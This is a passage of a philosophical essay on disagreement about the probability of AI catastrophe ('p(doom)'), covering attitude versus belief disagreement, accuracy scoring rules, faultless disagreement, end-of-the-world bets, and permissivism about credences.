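| Same credence | Both say 0.10 and would accept 0.01. Both want to stop. | Both say 0.10. One would accept 0.01 and wants to stop. The other would accept 0.15 and wants to continue. |
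| Different credence | One says 0.20 and wants to stop. The other says 0.001 and wants to continue. Both would accept 0.01. | One says 0.20, would accept 0.01 and wants to stop. The other says 0.001, would accept 0.15 and wants to continue. |

Leila and Greg are like John and his mother, who agree about the dangers of football. Neither has to think the other has misjudged the probability. If each wants the other to change their mind about whether to continue, they disagree in attitude by both of Stevenson's definitions.

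The pair with different credences and the same tolerance also have opposed attitudes to continuing, but only because they disagree about the risk. If they came to share a credence, they would want the same thing. Stevenson's account allows for opposed attitudes that result from different beliefs. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two researchers both want to cure a disease, but they disagree about whether to try a treatment because only one of them believes it will work.

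Evidence could also end the clash between Leila and Greg, but only if it moved their shared credence far enough. Both would want to continue if they came to think the risk was 0.005, and both would want to stop if they came to think it was 0.50. Their tolerances for risk would still differ, but they would agree on what to do. If their estimate moved only to 0.08 or 0.12, one would still want to continue and the other to stop.

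People who differ in both credence and tolerance can still favor the same policy. Someone with a credence of 0.20 who would accept a risk of 0.25 wants development to continue, and so does someone with a credence of 0.001 who would accept only 0.01. They might sign the same petition without noticing that they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Whether two people support the same policy is therefore weak evidence of whether they share a p(doom).

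Some moral disagreements about risk don't involve a conflict of attitudes. Suppose, to adapt an example from Björnsson, that Leila thinks stopping would be better and Nadia thinks stopping and continuing are equally good. Nadia doesn't mind if Leila gets her way, so their attitudes don't conflict, but they clearly disagree about whether the two options are equally good. People can also make the same moral judgment and want different things. A researcher who enjoys the work might want it to continue, as Greg does, while sincerely judging, as Leila does, that a 10% risk is unacceptable. Philosophers disagree about whether someone can make a moral judgment without being moved by it at all, but most accept that people's desires sometimes fail to match their judgments.

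### Whether expressivism's rivals can use the same account

Expressivists have used disagreement in attitude to argue against subjectivism, the view that someone who calls an action wrong is reporting her own attitude to it. Tersman (2021), in *Moral Disagreement*, gives the example of Jane, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who says that it is permitted. On a crude subjectivist view, they can both be right about their own attitudes, which leaves their disagreement unexplained (the problem of lost disagreement). An expressivist can say that they disagree because their attitudes clash.

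But Jane's and Eric's attitudes don't depend on which theory of their sentences is correct. If a clash of attitudes is enough for disagreement, subjectivists can also say that they disagree, even though both have described themselves correctly. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit raised this difficulty for expressivists in 1998, and Dreier made a similar point in 1999. Tersman notes that relativists can also explain disagreement as a clash of attitudes without giving up the view that moral judgments are beliefs.

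Huvenes's proposal about credences applies the same approach to probability, so contextualists can say that the pessimist and the optimist disagree even if both have described their evidence correctly.

Expressivists could reply that their view guarantees the conflict. Björnsson argues that if people who make opposite moral judgments always disagree, then whatever makes them disagree must always accompany those judgments. It is hard to see why an attitude would always accompany a judgment that only describes something. Expressivists about probability think that anyone who sincerely says "20%" expresses a credence of 0.20, which conflicts with the optimist's 0.001. On the simplest contextualism, someone could truly say "20%" because her information supports that figure, but have a credence of 0.001 because she can't bring herself to take the danger seriously.

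The contextualist would then find no conflict between her credence and the optimist's. This seems right, because she is no more confident than he is that a catastrophe will happen. Expressivists may better explain why the *sentences* "20%" and "0.1%" always seem to conflict, but it doesn't follow that they better explain why the people who say them disagree.

### Several relations called disagreement

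The pessimist and the optimist have different credences but both want to avoid a catastrophe, while Leila and Greg have the same credence but want different policies. Asking which pair *really* disagrees assumes that only one of these relations counts as disagreement. Huvenes rejected this assumption in *Varieties of disagreement and predicates of taste* (2012), defending contextualism about taste by arguing that people can disagree without having conflicting beliefs. *Disagreements* (Cohnitz and Marques, 2013) introduces a journal issue on the varieties of disagreement in different areas of discourse.

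Yalland argues that "disagreement" is ambiguous. He thinks that accounts based on beliefs, desires, prescriptions and plans each describe some genuine cases, but that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will cover them all. He discusses Max Kölbel, who compares agreement between people with agreement in grammar. A noun and an adjective can agree in gender but not in number, and it would be pointless to ask whether they agree overall. In the same way, the pessimist and the optimist can agree in what they want but disagree about how likely it is.

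Pluralism may seem too convenient, because the defender of any account of disagreement can answer a counterexample by saying that it involves a different kind of disagreement. Pluralists also need some limit on what counts as disagreement. Yalland recognises this when he points out that he doesn't disagree with his dogs just because he is human and they are not. Björnsson would prefer a unified explanation of why some differences between people's states of mind are disagreements and others, such as imagining incompatible things, are not. Worsnip's idea of interpersonal incoherence is an attempt at one, since it covers both credences and intentions.

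Even if some account unifies the two kinds of disagreement, it will still matter which kind people have, because different things would resolve each. The pessimist and the optimist can compare evidence about whether humans could control a superhuman AI. Leila and Greg could do the same, but unless the evidence moved their shared figure of 10% below 1% or above 15%, they would still have to discuss how much risk a cure for many diseases is worth.

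## Testing whether one party must turn out less accurate

Leila and Greg have the same credence in a catastrophe, so their figures will turn out equally accurate whatever happens by 2100. Either the pessimist or the optimist, however, must turn out less accurate than the other. If there is a catastrophe, the pessimist's 0.20 will have been closer to the truth, and if there isn't, the optimist's 0.001 will have been. Palmira thinks facts like this are why a difference in credence counts as disagreement.

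### Accuracy that rules out accuracy

Palmira defines disagreement using accuracy conditions, which are what the world has to be like for an attitude to be accurate. On this definition, two people disagree if and only if meeting the accuracy conditions of one person's attitude would by itself make the other's inaccurate. Suppose Frank believes that it is raining in Barcelona and Emily believes that it isn't. If it is raining there, Frank's belief is accurate, and that alone makes Emily's inaccurate.

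The words "just by itself" matter because two people who can't both be right don't always disagree. If one believes that 7 is even and the other believes that it is raining, they can't both be right, because the belief about 7 can't be right. But they don't disagree, since whether 7 is even has no bearing on the weather.

The definition comes from *Towards a Unified Notion of Disagreement* (2013), which Palmira wrote with Delia Belleri. Palmira's *To agree or to agree to disagree* (2012) used an earlier wording, in which both people *accept* something. Acceptance seems to be all or nothing, so it is hard to say what a person with credence 0.20 in a catastrophe accepts about it. The 2018 definition covers any belief-like attitude, including a credence.

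In *Doxastic Disagreement* (2014), Teresa Marques proposes a condition close to MacFarlane's requirement that the two attitudes can't both be accurate. According to Cohnitz and Marques, her condition is that if one person's attitude is correct, the other's cannot be. She offers it as a replacement for a test used by the philosopher Andy Egan, under which two people disagree if nobody could rationally hold both their attitudes. Marques thinks this test counts too many cases as disagreements. For instance, nobody could rationally hold both Andy's and David's beliefs about their own lunches, but both beliefs can be right. The same goes for Jane and June in the Mars case.

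MacFarlane allows an attitude to be accurate relative to one assessor and inaccurate relative to another. Marques objects that this turns disagreements into pointless conflicts, and her own account assumes that correctness is the same for everyone. Palmira's test can avoid this dispute for p(doom) because it compares each credence with what happens by 2100, which doesn't depend on anyone's information.

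Palmira gives separate versions of the definition for outright belief and for credence. An outright belief is accurate if it is true and inaccurate otherwise. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the truth. If the Lockean Thesis is correct, outright belief is just a high enough credence, so disagreements in outright belief are a subset of disagreements in credence. If the thesis is wrong, there are two kinds of disagreement, but Palmira thinks they are still related because belief and credence both aim at the truth.

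### Scoring 0.20 and 0.001

A scoring rule measures how far a credence is from the truth. Palmira uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 if the proposition is true, 0 if it is false). A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect.

| | Catastrophe by 2100 | No catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 |
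| Optimist | (0.001 − 1)² ≈ 0.998 | (0.001 − 0)² = 0.000001 |

If there is a catastrophe, the optimist will turn out less accurate, and otherwise the pessimist will. This is true on any scoring rule that rewards closeness to the truth, whether or not it squares the error. Moving a credence closer to 1 always moves it further from 0, so one of two different credences in the same proposition must be closer to the truth.

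The calculation uses only the two credences and the outcome, not a true probability of catastrophe, so it works even if "the probability of doom" refers to nothing. An expressivist can accept it, and so can a contextualist who thinks both people have correctly described what their own evidence supports.

This also gives the pessimist and the optimist something to estimate after all. Following the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce, Palmira treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value. The comparison with surveyors estimating the height of a hill then partly works, but the pessimist knows that her estimate of 0.20 can't be exactly right, because the truth value will be 1 or 0. Her estimate can still be reasonable, just as someone who doesn't know how many children a family has might estimate 1.8 to avoid being far off, knowing that no family has 1.8 children.

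Pessimists and optimists can also disagree before 2100, because the definition is about what *would* make each credence less accurate, and that is already settled. Palmira wants this result because he thinks whether people disagree shouldn't depend on which of them is right.

### Repairing the definition

A credence between 0 and 1 is never simply wrong. *Credal (peer) disagreement*, the abstract of a University of Kent talk, raises this as a problem for the idea that learning that an equally well-placed person disagrees with you gives you a reason to think you are mistaken. If "mistaken" means having a false attitude, the idea doesn't apply to credences. The abstract adds that the obvious solution, replacing truth with degrees of accuracy, is empty unless someone makes it more precise.

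The pessimist already knows, without hearing from the optimist, that her credence will turn out somewhat inaccurate. Palmira's definition has the same trouble if we read it literally. Suppose two people both have credence 0.20. If there is a catastrophe, both score 0.64. Each credence is then somewhat inaccurate, so the definition seems to imply that they disagree. But in his example about Marc and Lucy, Palmira says that the outcome would make one credence *more* inaccurate than the other. If the definition requires this, two people disagree about the proposition exactly when their credences differ.

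Palmira's explanation of how a credence's accuracy conditions are fulfilled also needs a correction. He says that they are fulfilled to the maximum degree only by the highest credence in a true proposition, and to the minimum degree only by the lowest credence in a true proposition. Every other degree also requires a true proposition. Suppose there is no catastrophe by 2100. The optimist then has credence 0.001 in a false proposition, so by these rules its accuracy conditions aren't fulfilled to any degree, though its Brier score is almost perfect. One could reply that he also has credence 0.999 in the true proposition that there will be no catastrophe, but it is simpler to say that a credence's accuracy conditions are fulfilled to the degree that the credence is close to the proposition's truth value, whether that is 1 or 0. Palmira seems to intend this, since he goes on to score Marc and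 Lucy for the case where it isn't raining.

The test has a more serious limitation when people's credences are about different events. Suppose Vera has credence 0.10 in human extinction by 2100, and Hugo has credence 0.05 in extinction or permanent disempowerment. As we saw, one person couldn't coherently hold both credences, but could if the figures were swapped. Yet with either set of figures, one of them will score worse than the other whatever happens. So when two people's credences are about different events, the fact that one must score worse is not enough to show that they disagree.

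One solution is to add the two scores together. In 1998, Joyce used accuracy to argue that credences should follow the rules of probability. For the Brier score, the argument relies on the theorem that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a better total score whatever happens. Vera's and Hugo's credences are incoherent when combined, and giving both events a probability of 0.075 gets a better total score whatever happens.

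| Credences (extinction; extinction or disempowerment) | Total if extinction | Total if disempowerment only | Total if neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10; 0.05 | 1.7125 | 0.9125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.075; 0.075 | 1.71125 | 0.86125 | 0.01125 |

No alternative pair is more accurate than the swapped figures, 0.05 and 0.10, in all three cases. So accuracy can distinguish the conflicting pair from the compatible one. But this test assesses the two credences together, not whether the accuracy of one would reduce the accuracy of the other. It is a version of non-cotenability that uses accuracy to explain what is wrong with holding both credences. When both credences concern the same event, as the pessimist's and the optimist's do, Palmira's definition doesn't need that explanation.

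### What each expects of the other

The pessimist thinks there is an 80% chance of no catastrophe, and so an 80% chance that the optimist will score better than she does. The optimist puts that chance at 99.9%. Both would therefore say that the optimist's figure will probably turn out closer to the truth. This is awkward for anyone who argues that they must disagree because one of them must be less accurate, since they both make the same guess about who it will be.

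But the size of the error matters too. The pessimist will do worse by only about 0.04 if there is no catastrophe, while the optimist will do worse by about 0.36 if there is one. To take both possibilities into account, the pessimist can multiply the score for each outcome by her credence in that outcome and add the results, which gives the expected score.

The pessimist expects her own credence to score (0.20 × 0.64) + (0.80 × 0.04), or 0.16, and the optimist's to score (0.20 × 0.998) + (0.80 × 0.000001), or about 0.1996. She therefore expects him to do worse by 0.0396. Using his own credence, the optimist expects to score about 0.001 and expects the pessimist to score 0.0406, so he expects her to do worse by the same amount.

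The two differences are equal under the Brier score. Someone with credence p expects a credence of q to score p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p − 2pq + q². She expects her own credence to score p − p². The difference is (p − q)², which is the same when p and q are swapped. It is also positive whenever p and q differ, so two people who disagree always expect each other to score worse.

The logarithmic score, another common rule, is minus the natural logarithm of the credence a person gave to what happened. If there is a catastrophe, the pessimist scores 1.61 and the optimist 6.91. If there isn't, she scores 0.22 and he scores 0.001. The pessimist expects to score about 0.50 and expects the optimist to score about 1.38, which is about 0.88 worse. The optimist expects her to do about 0.22 worse than him. Each still expects the other to do worse, but the pessimist expects a much bigger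 difference because the logarithmic score heavily penalises a tiny credence in something that happens.

These expectations help explain why a difference in credence, unlike a difference in weight, is a conflict. A person who weighs 60 kilograms needn't think there is anything wrong with weighing 80. But if the pessimist and the optimist care about accuracy, each has a reason not to adopt the other's credence, even if neither knows the other exists.

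Not every scoring rule gives this result. If we didn't square the distance from the truth value, the pessimist would expect to score 0.32 and expect the optimist to score about 0.20, so she would expect him to be more accurate. She would expect to do best by having no confidence in a catastrophe. This seems wrong, since her evidence might make a credence of 0.20 reasonable. Forecasters usually avoid such rules and use strictly proper ones, such as the Brier and logarithmic scores, on which each person expects her own credence to score better than any other. One party will be further from the truth whichever rule we use, but whether each expects the other to do worse depends on the rule.

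### How much they disagree

Palmira also uses accuracy to measure how much people disagree. The difference between their Brier scores, the obvious measure, depends on what happens. If it is raining, Marc scores 0.16 and Lucy scores 0.01, a difference of 0.15. If it isn't, he scores 0.36 and she scores 0.81, a difference of 0.45. It would be odd if they disagreed three times as much when it is dry, since neither has looked outside.

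To avoid this, Palmira takes the square root of each Brier score before comparing them. Marc's distance from the truth is 0.4 if it is raining and 0.6 if it isn't, and Lucy's is 0.1 or 0.9. The difference is 0.3 either way, which is the gap between their credences. The average of the two differences in Brier score, 0.15 and 0.45, is also 0.3. By this measure, the pessimist and the optimist disagree to degree 0.199.

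Two people with credences of 0.799 and 0.60 also differ by 0.199. But the odds of an event are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't, and the pessimist's odds of a catastrophe are about 250 times the optimist's. In the other pair, the higher odds are only about 2.65 times the lower. The last column below gives the expected difference in logarithmic score, calculated first using the higher credence and then using the lower one.

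| Credences | Gap | Odds differ by a factor of | Expected difference, Brier | Expected difference, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.001 | 0.199 | 250 | 0.0396 | 0.88; 0.22 |
| 0.799 and 0.60 | 0.199 | 2.65 | 0.0396 | 0.09; 0.10 |

The odds show how much evidence it would take to move one person to the other's credence. To get from 0.60 to 0.799, someone needs evidence that is 2.65 times as likely if the proposition is true as if it is false, which a fairly reliable witness might provide. The optimist, as we saw, would need a factor of about 250 to reach 0.20. By this measure, the optimist and the pessimist are much further apart than 0.60 and 0.799.

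The gap between two credences is especially misleading for rare events. If one person has credence 0.01 in human extinction and another has 0.001, the gap is only 0.009, which is smaller than the 0.01 gap in Palmira's borderline case of 0.25 and 0.26. Any threshold for disagreement that excludes his case also excludes this one, even though the first person thinks extinction is ten times as likely as the second does.

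Ordinary judgments of disagreement also depend on more than the gap. In *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo describe three people who assign probabilities of 0.52, 0.76 and 1 to the claim that climate change is happening. The gaps between neighbours are the same, but the first two people seem to disagree more than the last two. To test whether people generally judge this way, the researchers asked 238 US adults to rate claims about science, religion, politics or morality on a scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Participants then saw how other people had supposedly rated the same claims, and said how much they disagreed with each person. The size of the gap helped predict their answers, but so did other features of the beliefs, such as how extreme they were.

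This is evidence that people don't judge disagreement by the gap alone, but it doesn't show how to measure disagreement about unlikely catastrophes. On the 100-point scale that Oktar and colleagues used, credences of 0.001 and 0.01 would be less than one point apart. People's judgments may also be a poor guide, for instance if they are reacting to which side of the argument someone is on.

Comparing odds has problems too. Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent and a figure of 99 per cent differ by a factor of about 100 in odds, and so do 99 per cent and 50 per cent. Yet someone who says 50 per cent seems to disagree with the person who says 99 per cent much more than Yampolskiy does. And if one person has credence 0, no finite factor can turn her odds into those of someone whose credence is above 0.

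The best measure of how far apart two credences are probably depends on why we want to measure it. The difference between them shows how much a middleman could make from a doom ticket. Odds are better for working out how much evidence it would take to change someone's mind. We don't need either measure to apply Palmira's definition of disagreement, since one credence must be less accurate than the other however we measure the distance between them.

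### Being closer and reasoning better

Suppose two people estimate the probability that a fair die will land on six. One examines the die and says 1/6. The other says 0.9 because she dreamt of a six. If the die lands on six, the first person's Brier score is about 0.69 and the dreamer's is 0.01, where lower is better. The dreamer was much more accurate, although she reasoned badly and got lucky.

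Similarly, the outcome in 2100 will show whose credence was closer, but not who had better reasons. If there is no catastrophe, the pessimist will have been less accurate. She always thought this was the likely result, though, and unless inaccuracy is itself a fault, she may have done nothing wrong. A catastrophe wouldn't show that the optimist had reasoned badly either, since he never said it was impossible.

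Luck tends to matter less over many predictions. If the dreamer gave a probability of 0.9 to every roll, she would soon fall behind. But who does better can then depend on the scoring rule. Suppose one person gives a probability of 0.20 to each of 100 possible disasters, another gives each a probability of 0.001, and five of them happen. Lower scores are better, so the second person does better on the average Brier score (0.050 against 0.070), while the first does better on the average logarithmic score (0.29 against 0.35). The first person gets the better Brier score only if more than about 10% of the disasters happen, but gets the better logarithmic score if more than about 4% do.

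Human extinction by 2100 will happen once or not at all, so we can't average over a series of such outcomes. How well the pessimist and the optimist have predicted other things, such as elections or AI benchmark results, would be some evidence of how well they reason. But a person who is good at predicting next year's events may be no better than anyone else at predicting an unprecedented event decades away.

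### When nobody is left to score

A catastrophe could also leave no one to score the forecasts. A 2017 bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, dealt with this problem by having Caplan pay first. Caplan (2017) reported that he paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start. Yudkowsky has to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that isn't aligned with human aims hasn't ended the world before 1 January 2030.

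In an ordinary bet, the loser pays after the result is known. Here, if Yudkowsky turned out to be right, neither man would be around to settle the bet, so Caplan, the optimist, has to pay first. Caplan is willing because he expects to get his money back with a profit, and Yudkowsky has the use of $100 whatever happens.

But paying in advance doesn't make the bet a good measure of credence. Caplan called it mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent a year after inflation, because at that rate he could double his money without Yudkowsky. Scott Sumner, another economist, asked in a comment how it differed from any other loan, since mortgages presumably don't have to be repaid after the end of the world either. If so, it is hard to infer a p(doom) from the bet's terms. Suppose a pessimist could borrow $100 from a bank at 3 per cent above inflation. She would owe about $147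 in 2030 if the world survived, and nothing if it ended. She should prefer the bank to Caplan, however likely she thinks it is that the world will end.

Yudkowsky commented that the bet didn't necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan kept winning his. Yudkowsky wanted the world to survive, so he half-jokingly tried to use Caplan's record by getting him to bet on survival.

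In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colburn. Caplan paid Colburn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the start of 2030. The return is more than 18% a year, over three times what the original bet offered. Caplan also said he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, which he thinks they should do if they take their view seriously. This argument works better against someone who is nearly certain the world will end soon than against our pessimist. She thinks there is an 80% chance of no catastrophe by 2100, so she would probably have to repay whatever she borrowed.

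The bet's terms also distinguish extinction from catastrophes that would leave someone to score the forecasts. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth in 2030, even if AI has killed most people or taken control from the survivors. The pessimist would count either outcome as a catastrophe, and the survivors could record that her 0.20 had been closer than the optimist's 0.001. But in any record of forecasts about human extinction, the lowest forecasts will score best, because people can compile the record only if they haven't gone extinct. If such a record in 2101 gave the pessimist a score of 0.04 and the optimist a score of 0.000001, the scores would be correct, but readers would have to remember that nobody could have published the opposite result.

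## Deciding whether either party is at fault

The disagreement between the pessimist and the optimist may be faultless, since the less accurate of two forecasters may have done nothing wrong. But there is a short argument that no disagreement can be faultless.

### A proof that someone is always mistaken

In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one thinker believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. His main examples concern taste. Olivia believes Matisse is better than Picasso, and Felicity believes Picasso is better. Both know the paintings well and have thought about the question, so each seems to have exactly the opinion she ought to have.

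Kölbel also lists probability as a topic on which faultless disagreement might be possible. A footnote gives the example of Rob, who believes that Brazil will probably win the World Cup, and Mark, who believes that this isn't so. Each man's judgment fits the probabilities he started with and what he has learnt since. Subjectivists about probability think that this could still be true of both men, and that they could still disagree, even after exchanging all their evidence.

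The argument against faultless disagreement goes as follows, for any thinkers A and B and any proposition p.

1. A believes p.
2. B believes not-p.
3. Suppose that p. Then B believes something that isn't true.
4. It is a mistake to believe something that isn't true, so B has made a mistake.
5. Suppose instead that not-p. Then A believes something that isn't true, so by the same rule A has made a mistake.
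6. Either way, A or B has made a mistake.

Kölbel, a relativist, rejects the conclusion. He replaces the rule in step 4 with the rule that a belief is a mistake only if it isn't true from the believer's own perspective. Olivia and Felicity can then disagree without either being mistaken. Wright reports that most theorists have come to reject such faultless disagreement as incoherent, and he argues that relativism doesn't make satisfactory sense of it.

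The pessimist and the optimist may not need relativism to avoid the proof's conclusion. Let p be the proposition that there will be a catastrophe by 2100. The pessimist has credence 0.20 in p, so she doesn't believe it, and step 1 is false. Step 4 doesn't apply to her either, because its rule is about beliefs. We could try to write a similar rule for credences, but neither of the following two is plausible. If any credence that isn't perfectly accurate is a mistake, then the pessimist and the optimist are both mistaken whatever happens, and so is everyone else who isn't certain. If being less accurate than somebody else is a mistake, then the person who examined the die and said 1/6 made a mistake because a stranger had a lucky dream.

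We could instead let p be the proposition that the chance of a catastrophe is 20%. The pessimist accepts p and the optimist rejects it. If their credences are beliefs about evidential probability and they share their evidence, then steps 1 and 2 are true, and the proof shows that at least one of them has a false belief.

Expressivists may object that "the chance is 20%" is neither true nor false. Kölbel responds by restating the rule without mentioning truth: if not-p, it is a mistake to judge that p. Some expressivists, such as Simon Blackburn, want the judgments they discuss to stand in logical relations to each other, and Kölbel thinks they will have to accept the new rule. The conclusion then follows as before. Expressivists who deny such relations, as A. J. Ayer did about values, avoid the proof, but Kölbel says they can then no longer hold that the two parties disagree.

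An expressivist about probability can accept the rewritten proof fairly easily. Every coherent person will find fault with at least one of the two figures, but for the expressivist this may only mean having a different credence. To decide whether the pessimist or the optimist has made a more serious mistake, we have to look at particular faults.

### Four ways to go wrong

Incoherence is the easiest fault to define. The credences we know the pessimist and the optimist hold are coherent, but we know very little about their others. Suppose the optimist also has credence 0.5 that superhuman AI will arrive by 2100, and credence 0.05 that it will cause a catastrophe by then if it does arrive. To be coherent, he would need a credence of at least 0.025 in a catastrophe by 2100, which is 25 times the figure he gives, so he has made a mistake regardless of what the pessimist believes.

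A person can also mishandle evidence. Suppose the pessimist started with a credence of 0.01. She then read an article about a safety test whose result was five times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't, so by Bayes' theorem she should have raised her credence to about 0.05. A week later she read a second article about the same test, mistook it for new evidence, and raised her credence to 0.20. Her figure is now four times what it should be by her own standards. If a catastrophe happened, her forecast would turn out to be more accurate than the optimist's, but she would still have counted one result twice. The optimist could make the opposite mistake by ignoring a result he found unwelcome.

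Unlike the other faults, inaccuracy can't be identified until the outcome is known. It is also the only one we can be sure the pair will have, since both credences will be somewhat inaccurate and one will be worse than the other. But it is doubtful whether inaccuracy is a fault. People call a false belief a mistake without blaming anyone for it. Kölbel discusses a view on which one party to a dispute about taste has a false belief, although both have considered the evidence and reasoned flawlessly. He finds this puzzling, because a flawless thinker who lacked decisive evidence should have been more cautious and not formed a belief. This objection has much less force against credences, since a person who says 20% has already been cautious. She hasn't committed herself to either outcome, and it would be harsh to criticise her for not knowing which one would happen.

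Finally, a person can have a poor forecasting record. Suppose the pessimist has given a probability of 20% to each of 50 other events, and only one of them has happened. If she treated the events as independent, her own credences implied about a 1 in 5,000 chance that at most one would happen. Forecasters would call her poorly calibrated, because only 2% of the events she called 20% likely happened.

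The optimist's record is much harder to fault. Suppose he has given a probability of 0.1% to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none has happened. The chance of a clean record was about 90% by his credences, and about 37% by the credences of someone who gave each disaster 1%. The record therefore favours him over that person by a factor of only about 2.5. People who give tiny probabilities can go a long time before anyone discovers whether those probabilities were too small.

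Even a poor track record is only evidence that someone has made some other mistake. A pessimist who overestimates most dangers has probably overestimated this one too, but she might have taken unusual care over it.

### Whether expressivism removes the fault

Expressivism about probability talk seems to offer a quick way to show that the pessimist and the optimist disagree faultlessly.

1. There is no probability fact for "20%" or "0.1%" to describe.
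2. A person who states a probability is at fault only if she misrepresents a fact.
3. So neither the pessimist nor the optimist is at fault.

Even if we grant the expressivist the first premise, the second faces counterexamples. If it means that a person is at fault only if she misrepresents a *probability* fact, then the optimist whose other credences commit him to 0.025 is blameless, because he has no probability fact to misrepresent. But he has plainly gone wrong, and a bookmaker could exploit him. The pessimist who counted one test twice has gone wrong too. She may have misrepresented an ordinary fact, the number of tests, but she could also have moved to 0.20 out of carelessness, without forming any belief about that number.

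If premise 2 is instead about facts of any kind, including whether a catastrophe happens, inaccuracy and a poor track record could count as faults, because they depend on what happens. But then the conclusion no longer follows, because premise 1 is only that there are no *probability* facts.

People can go wrong without misdescribing anything. Intentions, like credences, don't describe anything, but a woman who intends both to catch the noon train to Leeds and to stay at home all day needs to change her plans. So expressivists can criticise credences on the same grounds as everyone else.

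So the quick argument fails. Its conclusion might still be true of a particular pessimist and optimist, if both are coherent and have handled their evidence well. Whether that is possible depends on what handling evidence well requires.

### De Finetti and coherence

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) wrote in the preface to his *Theory of Probability* that probability does not exist, meaning that probabilities are only people's degrees of belief. He measured a person's credences by the prices she would accept for bets, and he thought rationality required only that those prices not expose her to a Dutch book. If the pessimist and the optimist both meet this requirement, neither 0.20 nor 0.001 is a mistake in his view.

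De Finetti had a good answer, for many cases, to the worry that any opinion about probability is as acceptable as any other. Suppose two people are going to watch a bent coin being tossed. One expects heads on half the tosses, as firmly as if they had already seen 1 head in 2 tosses, and the other expects heads on a tenth, as firmly as if they had seen 1 head in 10. After they watch 1,000 tosses and see 300 heads, their credences in heads on the next toss will be about 0.300 and 0.298. De Finetti proved a general result of this kind about people who think that the order of the tosses doesn't matter. He could therefore explain why people with different starting points end up agreeing about coins and insurance risks, without supposing that they have all discovered the same probability fact.

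The explanation applies only when people observe a long series of similar events, though, and nobody will observe many arrivals of superhuman AI. The pessimist and the optimist can learn from other evidence, such as safety tests, but they may disagree about what the tests show. De Finetti's view gives us no reason to expect them to converge by 2100.

A subjectivist can also criticise some ways of handling evidence. Before the pessimist read anything, her credence in a catastrophe *given* the test result was about 0.05. She then learnt the result and nothing else relevant, but moved to 0.20. A bookmaker who knew in advance that she would do this could guarantee a profit by selling her one set of bets before she learnt the result and another afterwards. If coherence covers how credences change as well as what they are at one time, double counting is a kind of incoherence.

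But someone can be coherent throughout and still seem to reason terribly. The woman who dreamt of a six may always have been 90% confident that, if she dreamt the die would land on six, it would. When she has the dream and says 0.9, she is following her earlier credences exactly. De Finetti can say that he would never bet as she does, and that she will lose a lot of money if she carries on, but not that she has already made a mistake before the die lands. Most people would say that she has, because dreams don't predict dice rolls. If they are right, rationality requires more than coherence, and we need to know how much more.

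### How many credences the evidence allows

Philosophers who think that rationality requires more than coherence still disagree about how many rational credences in a proposition a body of evidence allows. Defenders of uniqueness think it allows only one, while permissivists think it sometimes allows several. If the pessimist and the optimist have the same evidence and uniqueness is true, at least one of their credences is irrational.

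*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) presents Roger White's main argument for uniqueness as a choice between studying some evidence and taking one of two pills at random. One pill would make you believe a proposition, and the other would make you believe its negation. If the evidence makes both beliefs rational, the permissivist seems to have no reason to prefer studying it, since you would end up with a rational belief either way. But studying the evidence seems obviously a better way to reach the truth. We can imagine the same choice with one pill that would give you a p(doom) of 0.20 and another that would give you 0.001. If both credences are rational responses to what is known about AI, it is hard to see why a forecaster should read the research rather than take a pill.

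Schoenfield replies that rational people can have different epistemic standards, which are ways of getting from evidence to opinions. For a Bayesian, a person's standards are her prior and conditional probabilities. Having standards involves thinking they tend to lead to the truth. The pessimist therefore has a reason to refuse a pill that might give her a credence at odds with her standards. She also has a reason to refuse one that would change the standards themselves, because she now thinks the new ones would be less reliable.

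White's supporters will ask why the pessimist trusts her own standards over the optimist's if she admits that his are just as rational. Schoenfield grants that she can't give a reason that doesn't rely on her standards, but adds that a believer in uniqueness must also rely on his way of weighing evidence to defend the claim that it is the only rational one. Both sides therefore have the same difficulty, though it is arguably worse for the permissivist, who prefers her own standards even though, unlike the believer in uniqueness, she doesn't think her rivals are irrational. Simpson, in *Permissivism and the arbitrariness objection*, argues that Schoenfield's version of the appeal to standards doesn't solve the problem, but finds the strategy useful and develops another version. *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”* reconstructs White's arguments and concludes that they fail.

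Schoenfield's main argument for permissivism is that nothing seems able to fix exactly one rational credence. In her example, uniqueness implies that, given her evidence, a single real number measures how confident she should be that there are more than three hundred elephants. General principles such as "infer to the best explanation" don't determine that number. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to find principles that would, but Schoenfield thinks he failed. A believer in uniqueness would have to say that one number is right and that nothing explains why. This is even harder to accept about an AI catastrophe, where the evidence includes expert testimony, laboratory tests and analogies with earlier technologies.

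The argument is strongest against the claim that evidence fixes a credence to many decimal places. It less clearly supports a gap as wide as the one between the pessimist and the optimist. A permissivist could accept that the evidence about AI allows any credence from 0.01 to 0.10 and still think that both 0.20 and 0.001 are irrational.

Permissivists also appeal to examples, such as Gideon Rosen's point that palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, though most of them seem perfectly rational. Alvin Goldman objects that two people rarely have all the same evidence, since they have lived different lives. Schoenfield answers that experts can share the evidence that matters, which is mostly in books and papers. She argues that if shopping in different grocery stores gave people different evidence about dinosaurs, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more relevant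 evidence than a philosopher who has visited more shops. AI forecasters may share less of the relevant evidence than palaeontologists do, because some of them work in AI companies and have seen models and test results that outsiders haven't.

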